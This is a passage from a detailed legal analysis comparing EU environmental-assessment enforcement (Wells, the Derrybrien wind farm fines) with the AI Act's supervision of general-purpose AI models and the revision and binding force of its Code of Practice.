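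The government also objected that Wells was using the Directive to strip the owners of their rights, which would amount to enforcing it against private parties. The Court disagreed, because the state had the duty to ensure an assessment, and if the owners had to stop work while the state caught up, the state's lateness was the cause. A citizen can rely on a directive despite "mere adverse repercussions" on other people, but not where the state's duty is directly linked to a duty that the directive places on someone else. The distinction is rather fine, since in practice a developer has to write the environmental report.

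The Court then held that every authority must undo the unlawful consequences of the breach as far as its powers allow, which can mean suspending or revoking the permit until the assessment is done. The state must also make good any harm caused by the failure to assess. The Court left the High Court to decide whether English law allowed the quarry's permission to be revoked or suspended or, if Wells agreed, whether she could claim compensation instead.

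Later rulings in the Commission's guide narrow these remedies. A state may set a reasonable time limit for challenging a permit, such as three years, but may not treat an unassessed project as properly assessed once the limit has passed. Compensation is also harder to get than *Wells* suggests. In *Leth* (2013), an Austrian case about aircraft noise and the value of a house, the Court held that a missing assessment does not by itself normally entitle the owner to compensation. The Directive doesn't forbid harmful projects, so the house might have lost as much value even if the project had been properly assessed.

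National courts do overturn permits. The Irish Times' *Shannon gas terminal permission is overturned by High Court* reports that an environmental group defeated an extension of planning permission for a gas terminal, after the Irish judge had asked the Court of Justice for guidance. Radio Kerry's *High Court formally quashes permission Shannon LNG project* reports that the group relied on the Habitats Directive, a separate law on nature protection, but it used the same method as Wells. The group, a charity, brought the case itself and did not have to wait for the Commission to sue Ireland.

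### The Derrybrien wind farm

The Commission's route was far slower in the case of a wind farm at Derrybrien, County Galway. The facts up to 2008 are in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (Case C-215/06).

The developer received permission for the first 46 turbines on 12 March 1998 and later for 25 more. The site covered 200 hectares of bog on a mountainside, with peat up to 5.5 metres deep. The developer had submitted environmental statements, as Irish law required, but had not examined whether the soil was stable.

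On 16 October 2003, construction work set off a landslide about 2 kilometres long, according to the European Commission. Peat poured into the Owendalulleegh river, killing about 50,000 fish and damaging their spawning beds. *Derrybrien*, a campaigners' article on climatechange.ie, puts the volume at 450,000 cubic metres and adds that the slide affected the town of Gort's water supply. The permission for the first two phases had expired just before the landslide. The developer obtained a renewal in November and resumed work in 2004 without a new assessment.

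That year local residents sent the Commission a report on the wind farm, according to Green News' *State fined €5 million over Derrybrien wind farm*. The Commission had been pursuing Ireland over its assessment rules since 2001. It sent a further formal notice in July 2004 and sued in May 2006.

Ireland's defence had some basis, because neither of the Directive's lists mentioned wind farms when the developer applied for the first permissions. But Annex II did mention peat extraction and road building, and the Court held that these works were inseparable from the turbines and likely to have significant effects in such a place. Ireland also blamed the landslide on construction methods and argued that no assessment could have anticipated it. The Court did not rule on what would have happened with a proper assessment, but it called soil stability "fundamental when excavation is intended". A proper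 study of deep peat on a slope would have had a good chance of revealing the danger.

On 3 July 2008, the Court ruled against Ireland over both the wind farm and Irish planning law. Irish law let people build first and apply afterwards for "retention permission", which had the same effect as ordinary permission. The Court objected that this could encourage developers to skip the assessment. A state may allow late assessments only as an exception, and may not let developers use them to get round the rules.

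Ireland corrected its law in 2010 by creating "substitute consent", a procedure for projects that should have had an assessment but went ahead without one. The wind farm's operator didn't apply for it, and the authorities didn't start the procedure themselves. Ireland proposed an assessment outside the statutory procedure, and talks with the Commission continued until the end of 2017, according to a minister's answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). The Commission lost patience in January 2018 and went back to the Court in April.

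On 12 November 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €5 million for past delay, plus €15,000 for every further day (*European Commission v Ireland*, Case C-261/18). According to the judgment, the Commission had requested a daily penalty of €12,264 and a lump sum that would have reached about €5.6 million by that date.

The Court rejected Ireland's arguments that Irish rules limited who could start the new procedure and that the permits were final. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-261/18 Commission v Ireland* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019), the Court also held that the Directive's obligations applied to the operator, because Ireland controlled it through its parent, the electricity company ESB. The rule that a directive cannot impose duties on a developer protects private companies, so it did not exempt this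 State-controlled operator.

ESB applied for substitute consent in August 2020. The national planning board refused it on 4 February 2022, and ESB decided the next month to close the wind farm permanently. The assessment therefore still had consequences even though it came more than twenty years late, but it could not undo the damage to the hillside.

The daily penalty ran for 815 days. By December 2022 the State had paid €15.98 million, all through its housing department, according to a minister's answer published by the Oireachtas (2022). Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm* gives the last instalment as €1.245 million, bringing the total to €17.225 million. Irish taxpayers paid this to the Commission. ESB lost its wind farm but did not pay the fines, and the residents who had complained received none of the money.

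The penalty came 21 years and eight months after the first permission, 16 years after the landslide and 11 years after the first judgment. Derrybrien is an extreme case, and some of the delay was the Commission's choice, since it spent more than nine years in talks after winning the first case. But even if the Commission had moved quickly, it would have needed two court cases to get a fine.

### How an AI provider answers

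AI companies answer directly to the Commission, which has exclusive power under Article 88 of the AI Act to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 need no national law to take effect, so a provider can never plead that it followed a faulty one. A wind farm operator can sometimes make that argument under the EIA Directive. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* points out that a business harmed by the state's mistake may claim compensation from the state.

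The Commission can also fine an AI company without a court's permission. It investigates, hears the company and decides, and the company must go to court to have the decision overturned. The Commission must still show a breach of Article 53 or 55, since breaking the Code is not an offence in itself.

The company pays the fine itself. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, about 35 times what Derrybrien cost the Irish State. The procedure could also be faster. The Commission fined X two years after opening proceedings under the Digital Services Act, but took 13 years to get from its first lawsuit over Derrybrien to a penalty. It has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the comparison shows only what the design allows, and the AI Office may be slower.

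### The cost of a single supervisor

The Commission's exclusive power also makes enforcement depend on one authority. Under the Act, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a risk. None of them can fine a provider or order a model off the market under these rules. If the Office has too few evaluators, or the Commission decides that a case would do too much harm in a trade dispute with Washington, the failure to act affects all 27 Member States.

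Wells did not need a decision from the Commission. National courts, with their thousands of judges, have to apply the EIA Directive whether or not the Commission is interested in a particular quarry. But a person who believes a company has tested an AI model badly has no permit to challenge. They could ask the EU's General Court to rule that the Commission wrongly failed to act, but they would have to show that the missing decision concerned them directly and individually, which is hard when the risk falls on everyone.

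They might try suing the company. A regulation, unlike a directive, can bind private parties in court, and in *Muñoz* (2002) the Court of Justice let a fruit trader sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on grape labelling. A national judge might not treat Article 55 the same way, because the duty is much vaguer than a labelling rule and the Act reserves its enforcement to the Commission. The claimant would also probably have no access to the Model Report. People harmed by a model may have a claim under ordinary liability law, but that comes too late to secure an assessment before release.

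There are still good reasons to have one supervisor. Derrybrien shows how reluctant a government can be to act against a company it controls. France had lobbied for lighter rules that stood to benefit Mistral, so a French authority supervising Mistral would have faced pressure. EU data protection law gives the leading role to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base, often Ireland for American technology firms, and critics have complained for years about slow enforcement there. Twenty-seven AI authorities would also compete for the few people able to test a frontier model.

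National courts are also slow to provide a remedy. Wells waited four and a half years from her first letter to the ruling in Luxembourg, and the High Court still had to decide what should happen to the permit. An AI model, unlike a quarry, may no longer be in use after such a wait. A more useful reform would keep the Commission as sole supervisor and give outsiders the right to a reasoned decision from the AI Office within a fixed time, and to challenge that decision in court.

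## Can either instrument keep up with AI, and could the Code be made binding?

The Code is quicker to revise than the EIA Directive, but any signatory can refuse the revised text. The EU could turn much of the Code into binding rules, but in July 2026 lawmakers removed the most direct way of doing this. The other ways are slow or depend on conditions the Commission can't easily meet.

### How long each text took

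| Text | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Call for participants, 30 July 2024 | Publication, 10 July 2025 | 11 months |
| 2014 amendments to the EIA Directive | Proposal, October 2012 | Deadline for national law, 16 May 2017 | 4 years 7 months |
| The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Proposal for the Act, April 2021 | First day of the duties, 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
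| July 2026 amendments to the AI Act | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Entry into force, 27 July 2026 | 8 months |

The AI Office called for participants two days before the AI Act entered into force. Its first consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments four times in all. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The experts missed that date by more than two months, which left companies only 23 days to read the Code before the duties took effect.

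Eleven months is still quick for a text that so many people commented on, but it leaves out the time spent on the Act, without which the Code has no legal purpose. The duties the Code supports took more than four years from the Commission's first proposal, almost as long as the EIA revision. They took two years and eight months even from the release of ChatGPT, which led lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose models.

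If anything, the EIA figure is too low. Spain passed its law almost 19 months after the deadline, so the revision took over six years there.

The last entry in the table is the most surprising. The dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* show that Parliament and the Council changed a binding law in less time than the experts needed to write a voluntary code. Lawmakers had an unusual reason to hurry, because the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 without the standards companies needed to follow them. They were also mostly giving companies more time, which industry resists less than a new burden. But the same regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so lawmakers can add a prohibition quickly when enough of them agree on it.

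Eight months is still a long time in AI. Four months after the Code's publication, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to one of the models the chairs had named as the most advanced.

Lawmakers partly avoided this problem by leaving the methods open. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so a company may have to use a test invented after the experts wrote the Code. The EIA Directive similarly requires reports to take account of current knowledge and methods of assessment.

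Fixed lists go out of date more easily. The EIA Directive's Annex II included wind farms only after the 1997 amendments, too late to cover the first permissions for the Derrybrien wind farm. The Code also has a fixed list of four risks that every signatory must assess, and its deadlines are fixed too. If a fifth risk became as serious as cyber-attacks, a signatory's general duty to look for other risks might cover it, but only a new text could require every signatory to assess it.

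### How the AI Office can update the Code

The Act contains little about revising codes. Under Article 56(8), in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the AI Office must "as appropriate" encourage and facilitate their review and adaptation, particularly as standards emerge. The European Commission has promised more firmly to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027. It may update the text sooner if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the rules reveals a problem. It has also allowed for a faster procedure than the one used in 2024 and 2025.

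Between reviews, the AI Office can clarify what the existing text means. For example, the European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk, interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose. It also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first. Companies now have some guidance on how seriously to take one of the commitment's measures, which requires them to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

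The study covers only one of the twelve commitments, so this is not a quick way to update the whole Code. The Signatory Taskforce can be faster. For example, the AI Office used the Taskforce's July 2026 meeting to discourage marginal-risk clauses. Neither method can add a new requirement, though. The AI Office can explain what "appropriate resources" means, but it cannot use an interpretation to move the Model Report deadline to a month before release.

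### Could signatories refuse a stricter version?

The Commission will send each updated text of the Code to the signatories and invite them to sign it, and a company that dislikes the new version can decline.

Suppose the 2027 version requires a Model Report 20 business days before release, and OpenAI signs it but xAI does not. The Commission's published answers on signing leave open whether xAI could keep relying on the 2025 text. The Commission could settle this by withdrawing its finding that the 2025 text is adequate. Like Meta, xAI would then have to explain its methods, and the Commission would presumably want a gap analysis against the new version.

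Refusing would therefore be less convenient for xAI, but the company could still sell its models in Europe. It could argue that its safety measures satisfied Article 55 in 2025 and that the article hasn't changed since. The Commission's best answer would be that the state of the art has changed. That would be a good argument about testing methods, but it would be weak support for a reporting deadline, since Article 55 doesn't set a deadline.

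Because companies can refuse a revised Code, they have bargaining power over the revision. Probably only about seven signatories have models with systemic risk. If three of them left, the AI Office would lose almost half of the developers that have promised it Model Reports, and would have to demand the information from those three instead. Google has already dropped commitments under the disinformation code before they became more demanding.

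National governments are less able to refuse an amended EIA Directive. The Council can adopt most environmental laws by qualified majority, so a government that votes against an amendment may still have to transpose it. It may do so late or badly, but it cannot choose to keep the old version.

Companies might accept more than this suggests. Google signed in 2025 despite its complaints about copyright and trade secrets, and leaving would attract unwelcome attention after the hacking incidents of 2026. Most signatories would probably stay if a revision added another risk to the list, but probably not if it made them wait for the AI Office's reply before each launch, because a developer could lose its lead over competitors during a delay of a few weeks.

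### The power that lawmakers removed

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) gave the Commission a simple way to deal with companies that would not sign. It could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act didn't define that phrase. The most natural reading is that every provider would have had to show compliance through the Code, whether or not it had signed, so Meta could no longer have offered its own methods instead. A more modest reading is that approval would have confirmed the Code as adequate throughout the EU while leaving other methods open.

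The European Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced all of Article 56(6) of the AI Act in the July amendments. Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses and monitors codes but has no power to approve one or extend it to companies that have not signed. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act still prints the repealed sentence granting that power below the new text, so readers could easily think it is still in force.

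Lawmakers wanted the Commission to impose harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary". Their argument that codes have too little legal effect to need approval is slightly circular, since only general validity could have given the Code greater effect. But the Commission had not used its power to grant general validity in the year after it endorsed the Code, and repealing that power fitted the general aim of reducing burdens on business. The repeal also removed the strongest ground for Ebers's worry that the Commission would turn the experts' additions into law.

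### Common rules under Article 56(9)

Lawmakers kept the Commission's other power to replace the Code. Article 56(9) lets it adopt common rules for all providers by implementing act, but only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The experts finished the Code three weeks before that deadline, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate the day before the deadline.

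Common rules might still be possible if the code is later found inadequate. Article 56(9) attaches its date to finishing the code, not to a finding of inadequacy. The amended Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes, which would make less sense if a bad result could have no consequences. A company could reply that Article 56(9) is about getting the first code ready, and that the fallback expired once that code was finished. The first reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

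If the Commission could use the power, it could probably write the four compulsory risks and much of the Model Report's content into common rules that would bind Meta as firmly as OpenAI. Article 56(9) refers to the topics that codes must cover, which include the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them. The Commission probably could not require developers to get a licence before release, because the Act has no such licence and an implementing act may not add to the law it applies.

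The adequacy condition is awkward because the Commission would have to declare that a code it had endorsed, and that 22 companies had signed in whole or in part, was no longer adequate. Those companies would lose their agreed way of showing compliance, so the Commission would need replacement rules almost ready. A committee of Member State representatives would also vote on the draft rules, and a qualified majority against would block them.

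The condition also does not clearly cover the most likely reason for wanting common rules, which is that the main developers refuse to sign a demanding new code written by the experts. The text of such a code would be hard to call inadequate, so the Commission would have to argue that a code without signatories fails to achieve its objectives. The amended Article 56(6) gives that argument some support, because it requires the Commission to look at what participants achieve as well as what the text covers.

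Lawmakers evidently did not object to common rules as a fallback. The same July amendments allow the Commission to adopt such rules for labelling AI-generated content if it finds the labelling code inadequate, and they set no date.

### Standards would not make the Code binding

A harmonised standard would replace the Code, but following it would still be optional. Companies that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity, and others could keep using their own methods.

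No standard for general-purpose models is close to ready. The Commission does not appear to have requested one, and the standards for high-risk systems have been delayed. It asked the European standards bodies for those in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In July 2026, lawmakers cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in early 2027 and the work met similar delays, it would still be unfinished in 2030.

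As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. These can cover general-purpose models, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This would be stricter than the present arrangement, in which a company outside the Code has to show only that its methods are adequate. But the Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request or failed to deliver an acceptable text.

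Standards bodies also work by consensus, which might produce a text that companies follow willingly. But relying on them would be a strange choice for anyone who thinks companies had too much influence over the Code.

### Changing the Act or its annexes

The surest way to make the Code's main requirements binding is for Parliament and the Council to write them into Article 55. The amendment would apply directly to every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code, and would not require national legislation. It would also answer Ebers's objection about democratic legitimacy, because elected lawmakers would have decided on the extra duties.

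Passing a stricter Article 55 would probably take longer than the eight months the July amendments took, because developers and some governments would fight it much harder than they fought a postponement. Reopening the Act is also risky for people who want tougher rules, since a majority could weaken Article 55 instead. The groups that have asked the Commission to enforce the existing text in full may well have this risk in mind.

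A smaller change, to the Act's annexes on technical documentation, might be easier. The Commission can amend them through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. It could add the Code's four risks to the annex under which providers already document their evaluations. Meta would then have to record what it had done about each risk.

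This could make one important part of the Code binding, though not all of it, and looks more practical than using any other power the Commission has left. The annex governs what a company documents and gives to the authorities on request, so the Commission couldn't use it to require a report before launch. The Commission would also have to show that it was responding to technological developments, which should not be difficult.

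### A regulation to speed up environmental assessments

The Commission has recently proposed a directly applicable regulation in environmental law too. Its purpose is mainly to make assessments faster.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (10 December 2025) calls for quicker planning and permits while keeping high environmental standards. The European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)* traces the concern about delays to the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, which found that long and uncertain permit procedures were holding back critical projects. According to McCann FitzGerald's *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*, the regulation would apply to assessments and screening under the EIA Directive and related laws, with special treatment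 for strategic sectors. Developers would get a single point of contact, more digital procedures and clearer time limits.

The proposal concerns AI directly because data centres are among the projects that could qualify for faster treatment. The EIA Directive's annexes do not name data centres, so authorities have to fit them under broader headings such as industrial or urban development. In this respect the Directive has not kept up with the AI industry, and the EU may start fast-tracking data centres before it lists them separately in the annexes.

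The Commission wanted the maximum time limits to be the same in every Member State, but Changeur, in *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*, reports that the MEP Emma Wiesner preferred that the authority announce a timetable at the start of each project, based on comparable projects in that country. Developers can plan more easily around a uniform limit, but a wind farm on deep peat may need months of soil studies that a warehouse on an old industrial site does not.

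*Reckless Risk-taking* (2026), by the environmental lawyers at ClientEarth, raises a broader objection, warning that the regulation and a companion proposal on permits would significantly alter national permitting systems, a bigger change than "speeding-up" suggests.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 30 September 2026 and announced it in *Simplification* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) describes the main changes. Governments want longer time limits than the Commission proposed, a closed list of strategic projects that future EU laws could extend, and more freedom in setting up the points of contact. They also amended a clause on "substantial preclusion", a rule that can stop people from raising an objection in court if they didn't raise it during the consultation. The Council says its version complies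 with the Aarhus Convention, a UN treaty on public participation and access to justice.

Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The centre-left S&D Group voted against, although it had helped negotiate the compromise. Its *Environmental assessments* objects to an amendment calling for a revision of the EU's two main nature protection laws, and argues that the real cause of delay is understaffed authorities. If the group is right about the delay, a legal time limit alone will do little to shorten it. Italian authorities already take far longer on average to screen a project than the existing Directive normally allows.

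Parliament and the Council must now agree on a common text. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of December, wants a deal by then. That leaves about five weeks from Parliament's vote, which is tight given the dispute over nature laws.

The proposal would be directly applicable, but that would not necessarily make it strict. Governments would not have to transpose the new procedures, so the long delays after earlier amendments should not recur. But if the final text weakened an assessment, it would do so in all 27 countries at once. It would also supplement rather than replace the EIA Directive and the national laws that transpose it, so it would not by itself correct a badly set size threshold in Austria.

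### National gaps under a regulation

The AI Act shows that even a regulation can depend on steps that national governments take late. By 2 August 2025, each Member State had to designate a market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026 nine states had designated both authorities, twelve had completed part of the process and six had designated neither.

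Two-thirds of the Member States were therefore still not ready more than ten months after the deadline. Several of them made a better start with the 2014 EIA amendments, even though rewriting a planning law should be harder than naming an authority. Denmark still had no national route for complaints that August, just after rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI began to apply, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

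The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cited the late authorities, along with the late standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Some governments' delays therefore helped postpone the rules for everyone, including companies in the nine states that had finished.

For general-purpose models the damage is smaller, because the Commission supervises their providers itself. But national authorities are supposed to report problems to the AI Office. Under the July 2026 amendments, an authority that suspects a breach by a product such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model, can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't.

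The request has to go through the country's single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list contained only eight for the 27 Member States, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). If a government has still not named one, its authorities have no way to send the request, even though they are entitled to a reply.
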